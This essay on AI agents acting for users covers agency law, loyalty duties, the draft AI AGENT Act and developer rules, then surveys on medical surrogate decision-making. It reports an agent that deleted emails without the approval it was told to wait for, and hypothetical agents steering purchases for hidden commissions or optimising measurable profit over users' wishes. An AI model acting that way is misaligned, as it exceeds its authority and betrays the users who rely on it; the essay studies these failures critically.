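Surrogates, trustees and legal agents are people or organisations, so a court can remove them or make them pay for the harm they cause. An AI agent that books a holiday does similar work, but American law does not recognise it as a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that, under the Restatement of Agency, only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and obligations can be agents. Agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

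### Who bears the cost of a bad choice

If an AI agent is legally only an instrument, a hotel booking it makes is its user's booking. The seller can generally hold her to the contract, as if she had booked the room herself. Her position is less certain when the software makes a mistake. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. It notes that existing rules on unauthorised transactions do not fit such cases neatly.

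A human agent who overspends may have to cover the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to spend up to 100 dollars on overnight mail who spends 150 and would have to pay the extra 50. A program has no money, so if it overspends, the loss must fall on the user, the seller, a payment company or the company behind the program.

The user may struggle to recover the money from that company. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that the common law is unlikely to impose an agent's duty of loyalty on the companies that develop AI agents or deploy them to consumers. An agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and Priceline's customers lost their case for a similar reason. A purchase can therefore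 bind the user even though nobody clearly owed her loyalty in making it.

Contracts settle some of these questions, but companies write most consumer contracts. If a provider's terms make the user responsible for everything the software buys through her account, she bears the risk of a vague instruction unless consumer law overrides the term. Sellers also set terms, and Amazon's let it close the accounts of customers who direct AI agents in breach of its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to insist on contracts that cover liability and record-keeping, but consumers can rarely negotiate theirs.

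Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about payment systems, because a bank can often reverse a charge if the software bought the wrong item or paid an unacceptable price. A reversal is much less likely to help when the user left the choice open. A user who asked for a week in Lisbon or Barcelona received what she ordered, even if she wishes the software had picked the other city.

An AI agent may also accept contracts while carrying out another task, since users often let it agree to a website's terms without stopping to ask them. Adam, the human agent who bought gaming books, had no authority to accept an unrelated arbitration clause. A software user may find it harder to escape such a clause, because there is no separate agent whose authority a court can find too narrow to cover it.

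### Interpreting vague instructions

Several scholars think agency law can still guide the design of AI agents. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which website, what to sell, whom to sell to or how to advertise, so the agent must exercise discretion. Kolt draws on the Restatement's rule that an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and on the duty to seek clarification in some circumstances. On this account, an agent's authority develops as the agent interprets its instructions and communicates further with the principal.

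Kolt acknowledges that asking has drawbacks and can defeat the purpose of delegating. A principal may also leave an instruction vague on purpose, because she expects the agent to know more than she does when the choice has to be made. A user who doesn't care which website her shop uses would find a question about it annoying. She might care much more whether the shop sold sturdy toys or disposable ones, even if either could make the million.

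Kolt suggests training "humble" AI agents that are uncertain about their principals' goals and so more likely to ask. This should work well if the user dislikes disposable toys and forgot to mention it. But if the agent learned that she had no preference, it would need some other reason to ask, as would the uncertain machines that Russell proposes.

Kolt also warns that AI agents may achieve goals that are easy to measure at the expense of goals that are not. Profit is easier to measure than whether the user would be proud of the shop, so an agent could treat the choice of toys as a question about profit and fail to detect that the user had left it open.

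Riedl and Desai compare the gaps in a principal's instructions to what computer scientists call an incomplete objective, a formal goal that leaves out things people care about. Agency law deals with these gaps through implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands the task to require. In their example, an agent must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. and may spend up to $100. UPS costs $95 and the US Postal Service $75. They think an agent who had heard of recent problems with the mail could reasonably choose UPS.

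Even this errand includes a small value choice, because the principal never said how much extra reliability was worth to her. The law can leave that choice to the agent because she set a limit of 100 dollars and the stakes are low. Riedl and Desai see value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, as the technical counterpart of implied authority. The comparison helps rule out absurd ways of doing a task. But developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and none of these determines whether this user would pay 20 dollars for extra reliability. A model with a typical answer may give it to every user who left the question open, which is a version of Thoma's moral proxy problem.

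### Loyalty when neither option is worse

Riedl and Desai argue that alignment research has neglected loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and her AI agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425. The agent buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may think the agent served her well, since she paid less than her limit and never saw the other offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

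In another of their examples, the software passes over the cheapest phonograph for one from a seller who has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values in the model's training. They think this is also disloyal if the user loses a benefit as a result. The case resembles that of the agent who sold to the buyer who gave to the poor, except that here the charitable preference came from the developer's training.

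Their examples are easy to judge because the user pays more for the same thing. If both phonographs cost 425 dollars, the user loses nothing by getting the one from the kinder seller. Riedl and Desai describe loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit, a standard that favours neither purchase. It also favours neither when the options differ but are on a par, such as a phonograph with better sound and one with a better cabinet. A company could then take a commission for steering users towards one of them, and no user could prove a loss, although the Restatement's rules for human agents would not require proof of loss.

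Kolt suggests that an AI agent could be presumed disloyal unless it can explain how its actions promote the user's interests. That would help expose the 25-dollar overcharge. It would help less when options are on a par, because there are good reasons for either and the software could always cite those for the sponsored product. The user would learn more from being told about the commission.

### Where the analogy with human agents fails

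Riedl and Desai themselves warn against equating software with human agents. The law disciplines people partly by threatening them with damages or prison, and neither threat works on a program. Kolt adds that commissions and bonuses do not work either, because the agent has to want money. A developer could program an AI agent to care about its own resources, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control.

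Kolt also observes that human agents often fail because of bad motives, whereas AI agents often fail because of incompetence. The duty of loyalty was designed mainly to address bad motives. An AI agent with no interest in the outcome might still settle an open choice badly because it did not recognise that the choice was open.

Some legal tests, including those for actual authority and for the duty to pass on information, also depend on what an agent believes or knows. Researchers have not established what an AI agent "knows" in this sense. Courts could partly avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable person with the same information would have believed. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can apply objective standards to AI systems that have no intentions.

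The more immediate danger is that users will rely on protections that do not exist. If a company offers someone an "agent", she might expect the company to put her interests first and to compensate her if it doesn't. She might hand over choices that she would have kept if the company had called the product a shopping program. Genasci Smith and colleagues call agency law a template for the duties companies should have, and say that imposing those duties would take a statute or regulation.

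### Permission to enter a website

A website's owner may object to an AI agent's presence even if the agent is its user's instrument. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop using its browser assistant to shop on Amazon for Amazon's customers. The court relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Amazon had withdrawn its permission, and the court held that the customers' consent was not enough.

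The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order in August. It held that the customers themselves were accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, because the assistant ran in the browser on their own computers. It left open whether a company with more control over its AI agent might itself count as accessing the website. The lawyer Zefang Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, thinks where the software runs is a poor test, since many AI agents now run on their providers' computers. Wu would instead ask whom the software is acting for.

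Wu proposes that courts presume that an AI agent carrying out a user's task shares the user's permission to enter the website. The presumption would cover only that task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A website could defeat it by showing that the agent's provider had used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for a separate commercial project. One of Wu's reasons is that the statute creates crimes, so people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing one.

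The presumption is sensible for this purpose, but it concerns entry and not the choices an AI agent makes once inside. A program sent to buy a toaster is acting for its user whichever toaster it picks. If it also opens a store credit card by mistake, it has done something that would exceed a human agent's authority. But the mistake serves no project of the provider's, so on Wu's account the provider would probably not be guilty of hacking. Wu leaves the question of whether the user must keep the card to agency and contract law.

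### Making companies fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues would give the user a stronger claim by making developers and deployers fiduciaries. The companies would owe the duty because software has no legal personality and no assets. It would apply only when an AI agent under their control used authority that a user had delegated, and only to that task. The brief recommends starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare, where fiduciary duties already exist. Companies would have at least four obligations:

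1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. Prevent it from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
3. Use data from its work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before actions in sensitive areas that a statute would define.

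The first obligation, disclosure, is especially useful when options are on a par. The second requires material harm to the user's interests, which she may be unable to show if the sponsored hotel is as good as any other, but disclosure still gives her a reason to look at the alternatives. The authors doubt disclosure is enough on its own, because she may lack the time to evaluate it and may never see the options the software rejected.

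The fourth obligation comes closest to a rule about when to ask. The paper rejects a general requirement for human approval, since that would make AI agents pointless, and focuses on actions with severe consequences that are hard to reverse. The obligation would probably cover moving a user's pension. Whether it covered accepting a job would depend on how legislators defined the list of such actions. It would leave out many open choices that matter to the user but are easy to undo, such as the wording of a message to an estranged brother.

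Asking for consent also does not necessarily give the user the choice. Suppose an AI agent compares two pension funds, one with lower fees and one that avoids arms manufacturers, then asks the user only whether to move her savings to the first. She can refuse, but if she does not know about the second, she has not chosen between low fees and avoiding arms. A better rule for hard choices would require the agent to show her both funds and explain the main difference.

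A legal duty to ask also needs software that waits for an answer. The brief reports that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. The brief proposes requiring companies to report such incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It argues that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users often cannot see a breach of loyalty and usually lose little from each one.

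### The AI AGENT Act

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner's office released in June 2026, would impose similar duties. It would give people the right to use "custodial user agents", meaning software they have expressly authorised to act for them, on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The companies providing this software would have to register with the FTC.

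The draft forbids an AI agent to manage a user's affairs in any way that "is inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", and has no separate rule for choices the user's instructions don't cover. It also forbids acts that benefit the AI agent to the user's detriment or cause her reasonably foreseeable harm. The AI agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.

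These duties would resolve some gaps. If a user asks for a good hotel in New York and has always paid about 200 dollars a night, she can reasonably expect not to get a suite for 2,000. The draft does not expressly require the software to ask her before booking the suite, but the duty of care might, because an ordinarily prudent person would ask. Such a requirement would be close to the English rule that an agent must act reasonably in relying on his own reading of an ambiguous order.

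The duties give less guidance on a hard choice. If the user asks for a week in Lisbon or Barcelona, either booking is consistent with her directions and reasonable expectations, and a prudent person might make either. The draft would apparently let the software pick. Accepting a job in another city under a general instruction to handle her messages would be much harder to justify, because few people would expect that instruction to change where they live.

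The draft's rule against self-dealing is weaker than the Restatement's in one way, because an AI agent would break it only if it benefited "to the detriment of the user". Detriment is hard to prove when two options are on a par. A user whose AI agent chose Lisbon because of a secret commission would do better to argue that she reasonably expected it not to take commissions. The draft is stricter about consent. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest, but neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive the draft's duties. A user could still give the software broad discretion, since her directions help determine what those duties require.

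Senator Mark Warner's office summarises the draft as letting people appoint software to act in their best interests. The duties listed in the draft are narrower. They mostly forbid harm and disloyalty, and do not require the software to find the best option. This suits open choices better, because an AI agent cannot breach a duty by failing to find the better city when neither is better for the user.

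Under the draft, an AI agent could pass its authority to another company's system only if the user had expressly authorised this and could revoke the permission. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act similarly requires an express grant before a human agent may delegate. The Act also requires one for other powers, such as making gifts or changing a beneficiary, but the draft does not. The FTC could set special terms for particular commercial settings, including limits on what software may do there, which might fill some of the gap.

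AI agents would also have to keep records of their actions and show them to users on request. A user could then discover choices she did not know she had delegated, such as the price her software had been putting on an hour of her time.

The bill would require a provider to take reasonable measures to keep its AI agents within their duties. Enforcement would focus on patterns of violations, which would count against the provider when the FTC considered fines or removal from the register, so a single bad booking might have no consequences for the provider. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent binds its user, or how to divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers.

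Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. The Stanford brief, published in August, still describes it as a discussion draft. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), his office's announcement, presents it as part of a package of AI bills. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill keeps the duties to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and act prudently.

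The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for digital credentials that limit what an AI agent may do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an AI agent now usually signs in with its user's credentials, so a seller cannot tell which requests go beyond the user's instructions. A limited credential might permit hotel bookings of up to 600 euros, so the seller could reject one for 900 euros. It would not help the agent choose between two hotels at 600 euros.

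### The rules developers write

Until Congress acts, much of an AI agent's behaviour when its instructions don't settle a choice depends on rules its developer has chosen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and then to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles a human agent's duty to interpret instructions reasonably and to ask when an ambiguity matters.

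But under the same rules, the model should settle many details alone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that a model acting for a user should fill in what her instructions leave out while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. If she asks for a week in either city and one hotel offers free cancellation, the model could book that hotel and tell her afterwards, while she still has time to change her mind. Controlling side effects is a good reason to prefer a refundable booking, but it does not show that the model should choose the city.

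The test about the user's intent works best for a request such as "somewhere warm", which could mean a beach or a heated cabin. The words "as appropriate" could also cover asking a user to choose between two cities she finds on a par, but the model has to judge whether the choice is important enough to ask her about.

OpenAI's rules also differ from agency law on whose instructions take priority. A human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. Under OpenAI's "chain of command", which Riedl and Desai describe from the February 2025 version of the document, the platform's instructions come first, then the product developer's, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant working for a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers information about the seller's own. Riedl and Desai accept that such an assistant is serving the seller. They object to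 the same behaviour in an assistant that a platform offers to help users shop, because the platform's hidden instructions could then override the user's interests. OpenAI has said that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than revenue, but this stated intention does not make every company that uses its models a fiduciary.

Anthropic relies heavily on the judgement of its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for Claude to read, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to discuss the model. It explains that Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because human writing has such a large role in its training. A model with good judgement might recognise that a job offer matters more than a toaster even if no rule mentions either. But a delegate also uses judgement to settle choices, and if the model chose a career for the user, even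 wisely, the user would not have made that choice.

Anthropic also cautions that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. So a user who wants to keep a choice for herself has reason to limit what the software can do as well as what she tells it to do. If she withholds her card details, for example, an AI agent can recommend Lisbon but cannot pay for the flight. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly advises businesses to grant AI agents only the access they need.

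## Surveys of what people want their delegates to decide

Courts and developers have to make assumptions about how closely people want a delegate to follow their wishes. Medical researchers have asked patients, and most would allow at least some departure from what they said. But these surveys are mostly about wishes patients have stated, so they are only indirect evidence about choices patients left open.

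### How much leeway patients would give

Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directive followed?*, interviewed 150 American dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that wish if doing so were in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39 percent would give no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway.

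Seventy percent chose one of the two extremes, so any single rule would suit many of these patients badly. The wording also favoured giving surrogates leeway, because it told patients to suppose that overriding their wish would be good for them, whereas an actual surrogate has to judge whether it would be and may be wrong.

*Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) used data on patients at five American teaching hospitals. Patients were asked whether, if they lost capacity, they would prefer to have their own stated wishes about resuscitation followed or to have their family and physician decide. Among 513 older patients, 71 percent preferred to have family and physician decide and 29 percent preferred their own stated wishes. Among 646 seriously ill patients, the split was 78 to 22. Neither answer fits well for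 a patient who wanted her family to start from her wishes and depart from them only in unusual circumstances. Because one answer covered both family and physician, the figures also don't show which of them patients trusted.

The most detailed answers come from *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013), which surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan. They imagined losing the ability to decide for themselves and said whether they would want to join each of four dementia studies. They then said "how much freedom or leeway" they would give a close family member to make the opposite choice.

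| Study described | Would definitely or probably join | Some leeway | Complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture to develop a diagnostic test | 84% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
| Trial of a new drug | 92% | 55.1% | 15.5% |
| Trial of a vaccine | 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| Early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery | 48% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

In an earlier national survey using the same four studies, a similar 55 to 67 percent granted some or complete leeway. But most people who gave leeway gave only "some", which the researchers did not define. One person may have meant that her son could react to an unexpected side effect, and another that he could weigh her wishes against his own opinion.

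Of the people who wanted to join a study, 74 to 81 percent would let a relative keep them out of it, while only 36 to 43 percent of those who did not want to join would let a relative enrol them. Part of the gap may arise because people who volunteer for research are more trusting, but for three of the four studies it remained after the researchers accounted for people's views on surrogate consent in general. Much of the leeway people gave relatives therefore looks like permission to be more careful than the patient had been. The hospital patients loosely fit this pattern, since those who did not want resuscitation were more likely to leave the decision to others, who could depart from that wish only by trying to keep them alive.

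The main reason people gave for allowing leeway was that their relatives would have more or better information by then; for example, a safer vaccine might be available. Those who refused it tended to say that decisions about their own fate were theirs and nobody should change them.

The first reason does not easily apply to a hard choice. The daughter choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for her mother's skin cancer already has the medical facts, and they don't favour either treatment, so she cannot claim to be responding to something her mother could not have known. But she isn't going against anything her mother asked for either, so even a patient who would give no leeway might not object to her choosing. Someone who feels strongly that her fate is hers alone might still dislike having her daughter choose, but the survey did not cover such cases.

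Kim and colleagues also tested whether thinking harder would change people's minds. They randomly assigned participants to a day of talks and small-group discussion, to the same slides by post, or to neither. The slides made no difference to leeway. The day of discussion increased it for three of the four studies, though not always at both measurements, immediately afterwards and a month later. The increases were small (0.15 to 0.19 points on a scale with three answers, where statistically significant). After a month, 71 percent of the discussion group would give leeway even over the gene transfer trial. These results suggest that people don't withdraw leeway after reflecting on it, but only 29 percent of the eligible people contacted had agreed to take part, and people willing to spend a day discussing surrogates may be unusually comfortable with them.

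### Wanting more than the right prediction

Many experiments on surrogates measure how often they guess the patient's answer. *When Life Imitates Art*, a 2014 chapter on end-of-life decisions, compares these experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples predicted each other's answers. The chapter objects that this research treats matching the patient's judgment as the goal and so overlooks how surrogates actually decide.

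A 2012 systematic review by Kelly, Rid and Wendler identified three goals that patients have: getting the treatments they want, keeping their family involved, and sparing their family a burden. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found the same three goals in a survey of patients at one hospital. Fewer than half of those patients said their most important goal was to get the treatment they wanted or avoid treatment they didn't want.

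The goals can conflict. Suppose a father would narrowly have preferred to continue dialysis, but cared much more that his son should not spend weeks agonising over the decision. If the son questions every relative and old friend, he may eventually find the treatment his father would have chosen, but only after the agonising his father wanted to spare him.

A defender of substituted judgment can accept these findings. The father's concern for his son is also one of his values, so deciding as he would have decided includes deciding how much effort the question deserves. The surveys therefore count against a narrow version of the standard, which requires the surrogate only to match the patient's choice of treatment. They don't justify ignoring that choice, since patients also say they care about getting the treatments they want.

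*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates, mainly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a national survey in which American physicians largely agreed that surrogates should put preferences first. A daughter whose mother gives her leeway may therefore have been inclined to take it anyway.

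She may also get a more cautious decision than she would have made. Participants in the Michigan survey were more willing to volunteer for research themselves than to enrol a loved one, by 0.17 to 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The difference is modest but appeared for all four studies.

### Choosing someone to trust

Kim argues that a person who entrusts a decision to someone she loves is exercising her autonomy, even if that person decides differently than she would have. On this view, a surrogate who has the patient's trust can respect her without making the choice she would have made.

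Um's *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* develops a similar idea. Entrusting someone with a matter means making her responsible for it, in the belief that she will take good care of it. A patient who appoints her sister for this reason wants her sister to decide, and a better prediction from another source would not give her what she wanted. People often treat a surrogate instead as an informant, chosen because she is likely to know the patient's preferences best. If she were only that, a computer that predicted those preferences more accurately could replace her. Um adds that trying to predict someone's hypothetical choice can itself be disrespectful to her autonomy.

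The argument is convincing for a patient who appointed her sister, but most patients have appointed nobody. The bioethicist David Wendler told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that he thinks about 20 percent of people have designated a surrogate, and that doctors otherwise turn to the next of kin in an order set by law. The surveys may support a prediction that most of the others would have trusted a relative if asked, but entrusting the decision to someone was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

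In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91 percent of patients wanted to include their family in future discussions about their care, but only 36 percent wanted to include physicians. Half had already discussed the end of life with relatives, and 6 percent with physicians. Wanting to include someone in the discussion doesn't necessarily mean wanting them to decide. *The Complex Dynamics of Decision-Making at the End of Life* lists a 2023 Israeli survey in which 76.5 percent of 605 people supported family involvement in end-of-life decisions, some of whom might give relatives no final say.

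*Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, a small trial, comes closer to choices that patients have left open. It reports on 17 patients who discussed their future treatment. They could describe their wishes broadly, such as not wanting to live in a vegetative state, but many could not say what they would want in specific circumstances. Eight were content to trust their family, together with the medical staff, to decide in their best interests. Some of these patients may have been trusting others to settle questions on which they had no preference, but the numbers are far too small to establish how common that is.

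None of this evidence extends readily to a stranger or a machine. A patient who says she would give a close relative complete leeway may be relying on decades of affection and on the relative having to live with the outcome, neither of which an AI system offers. She could still entrust a choice to an AI system, just as she could appoint an investment adviser she has never met, and she would be exercising her autonomy as much as if she appointed her sister. But someone would have to ask her about AI separately, because her answer about her family doesn't show what she thinks of AI.

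### What deciding costs the surrogate

Patients have good reason to worry about burdening their families. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, collected the research on how making treatment decisions affects surrogates and found that at least a third suffered an emotional burden. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study of intensive care in which a third of surrogates developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder, as did nearly 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions. On GeriPal, a podcast about the care of older and seriously ill people, a speaker recalled a surrogate describing the day a doctor "asked me if I wanted to kill my dad today".

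The 82 percent figure does not isolate the effect of deciding. People who make end-of-life decisions are often about to lose a parent or spouse, and some would have had the same symptoms if a doctor had made every decision. Still, Wendler describes a burden specific to the role. Surrogates who stop treatment feel responsible for the death, and those who continue it feel bad about what the patient goes through. Hard choices probably add to this burden. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) observes that often no treatment is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A surrogate in that position cannot justify the decision by citing the doctor's view of what works best.

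Many legal guardians of ventilated intensive-care patients would be comfortable with doctors deciding about invasive procedures that were not life-saving, according to a study that Emanuel (2012) comments on in *Know your patient*. But people may be comfortable with this arrangement without asking for it. In the Japanese survey *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, 41 of 60 family members described support they had hoped to receive. Only four wanted professionals to make the decision. Twenty-two wanted a prognosis, twenty wanted an explanation of the patient's condition and possible treatments, and eight wanted guidance for the family on how to make the decision.

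Researchers found the same pattern when they asked surrogates about a computer program that predicts a patient's preferences. Most of the experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported using one if it made predictions more accurate, but they wanted to decide how to use it. Wendler suggests that a doctor could tell the family that the program predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, then follow that prediction unless the family has reason to think otherwise. The family could object without having to make the decision from scratch. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates might feel obliged to follow a very accurate program and lose their freedom to act in the patient's best interests.

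When the patient had no preference, the program could relieve the surrogate only by presenting a guess as the patient's wish. The patient could help more by telling her daughter in advance to choose whichever treatment is easier for the family if the doctors can't say which is better. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* discusses interviews in which surrogates who could report a clear wish felt less burdened, which suggests why this would help. The daughter would still have to pick a treatment, but she could truthfully say she was following her mother's instructions.

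### What people would let AI agents do

Surveys about AI usually ask about kinds of task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much they would want an AI agent to do each of their tasks completely, and on balance favoured this for 46 percent of the tasks. They also chose among five levels of human involvement, from leaving the task entirely to the AI agent to being involved throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations.

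This evidence is useful because workers know their own tasks well, but a single task can contain both routine steps and open choices. An office manager might gladly let an AI agent schedule meetings and still be angry if it booked a client meeting over her daughter's school play. The agent could not tell from her high rating for "scheduling" which appointments she thinks only she should move.

People are more restrictive about relationships and faith. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Roughly three-quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. But about two-thirds said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and about three-quarters said the same about advising people on their faith. These answers concern AI's proper place in society,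 and someone who gave them might still ask a chatbot whether to call a former partner.

Neither survey measured what people would let an AI agent buy, and a general question about this would be especially hard to interpret. Someone who would let software spend 100 euros may be thinking of reordering the same coffee, and has not necessarily agreed to let it choose between flights to Lisbon and Barcelona, even if both cost less. Researchers would do better to describe both cities, let her say that she has no preference, and then ask whether the agent should book one or check with her first. They would also have to tell her who runs the agent and whether the company earns a commission, because her answer might depend more on that than on the price.

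## Experiments on predicting another person's choice

A surrogate whose patient left no instructions can still try to predict what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurate such predictions are, researchers describe the same imaginary illnesses to a patient who can still answer and to her surrogate. The patient says which treatments she would want, the surrogate separately predicts her answers, and the researchers count how often the two agree. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking, and the question is whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

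### How often surrogates are right

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report the pooled result of their 2006 systematic review. Across 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios, and the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin whom the law would appoint. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either group.

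*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies that asked about dementia and similar conditions, found comparable agreement, with a median of 71 percent and a range of 33 to 100 percent.

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether surrogates predict better when patients tell them more. The randomised trial involved 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they chose, mostly spouses and children. Some surrogates made their predictions unaided. The others first read a directive recording either the patient's choices in particular scenarios or her general values, and half of these pairs also discussed it. Neither directive significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment, with or without discussion. Among pairs in which the patient had never written a directive before, discussion did make people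 feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

Unlike Ditto's trial, two smaller studies in the dementia review linked discussion to more accurate predictions. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, but those families may have understood each other better to begin with. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Ditto's trial is better evidence of what a typical directive or conversation achieves because it was larger and assigned pairs at random.

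Raw agreement can also make surrogates look more perceptive than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about an imaginary stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 for this scenario and −0.02 for one about joining a clinical trial.

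Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over whose partners had taken the same survey. Almost 95 percent would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely. Only 81 percent correctly predicted their partner's answer, although assuming that every partner would forgo treatment would have been right far more often. About 82 percent said they knew their partner's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who said they knew them very well did predict better, getting about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they did not.

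*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, since their 68 percent accuracy is well above 50 percent. But a surrogate is supposed to know something about the particular patient, so a fairer comparison is with someone who knows only what most patients want.

### How changing answers limit accuracy

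The patients' answers that surrogates try to match can also change. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important various goals were to them. Only 61 percent gave a stable answer about extending life, while at least 80 percent were stable on each of the other five goals, such as comfort and independence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences.

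A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found more change. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. The review counted anyone who changed even once, so studies that asked more often tended to find more change. These results don't show that half of all patients would answer differently a week later.

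Some patients may have no preference for a surrogate to predict. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* (2020) reports that in four studies, between 12 and 42 percent of older patients did not favour any specific life-sustaining treatment or had not yet formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. These figures include both people who were undecided and people who may not have wanted any of the treatments. In one trial that Murali and colleagues describe, patients who began without a clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer.

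A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients lean towards accepting or refusing a treatment, but 15 percent of the time they give the opposite answer, perhaps because they slept badly. The other 20 have no preference, and if researchers insist on a yes or a no, they are equally likely to say either. Now imagine a surrogate who knows every patient's leaning perfectly:

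1. Among the 80 who lean one way, she matches 85 percent of the answers, which is 68 patients.
2. Among the 20 with no preference, she matches half by luck, which is 10 patients.
3. Her measured accuracy is therefore 78 percent, although she never misjudged anyone.

If these patients answered the question twice, about 70 percent would give the same answer both times, which fits the figure from Auriemma's review. On the same assumptions, a surrogate who scored the usual 68 percent would have identified the leaning of about 82 percent of the patients who had one. Surrogates may therefore understand patients better than the 68 percent score suggests.

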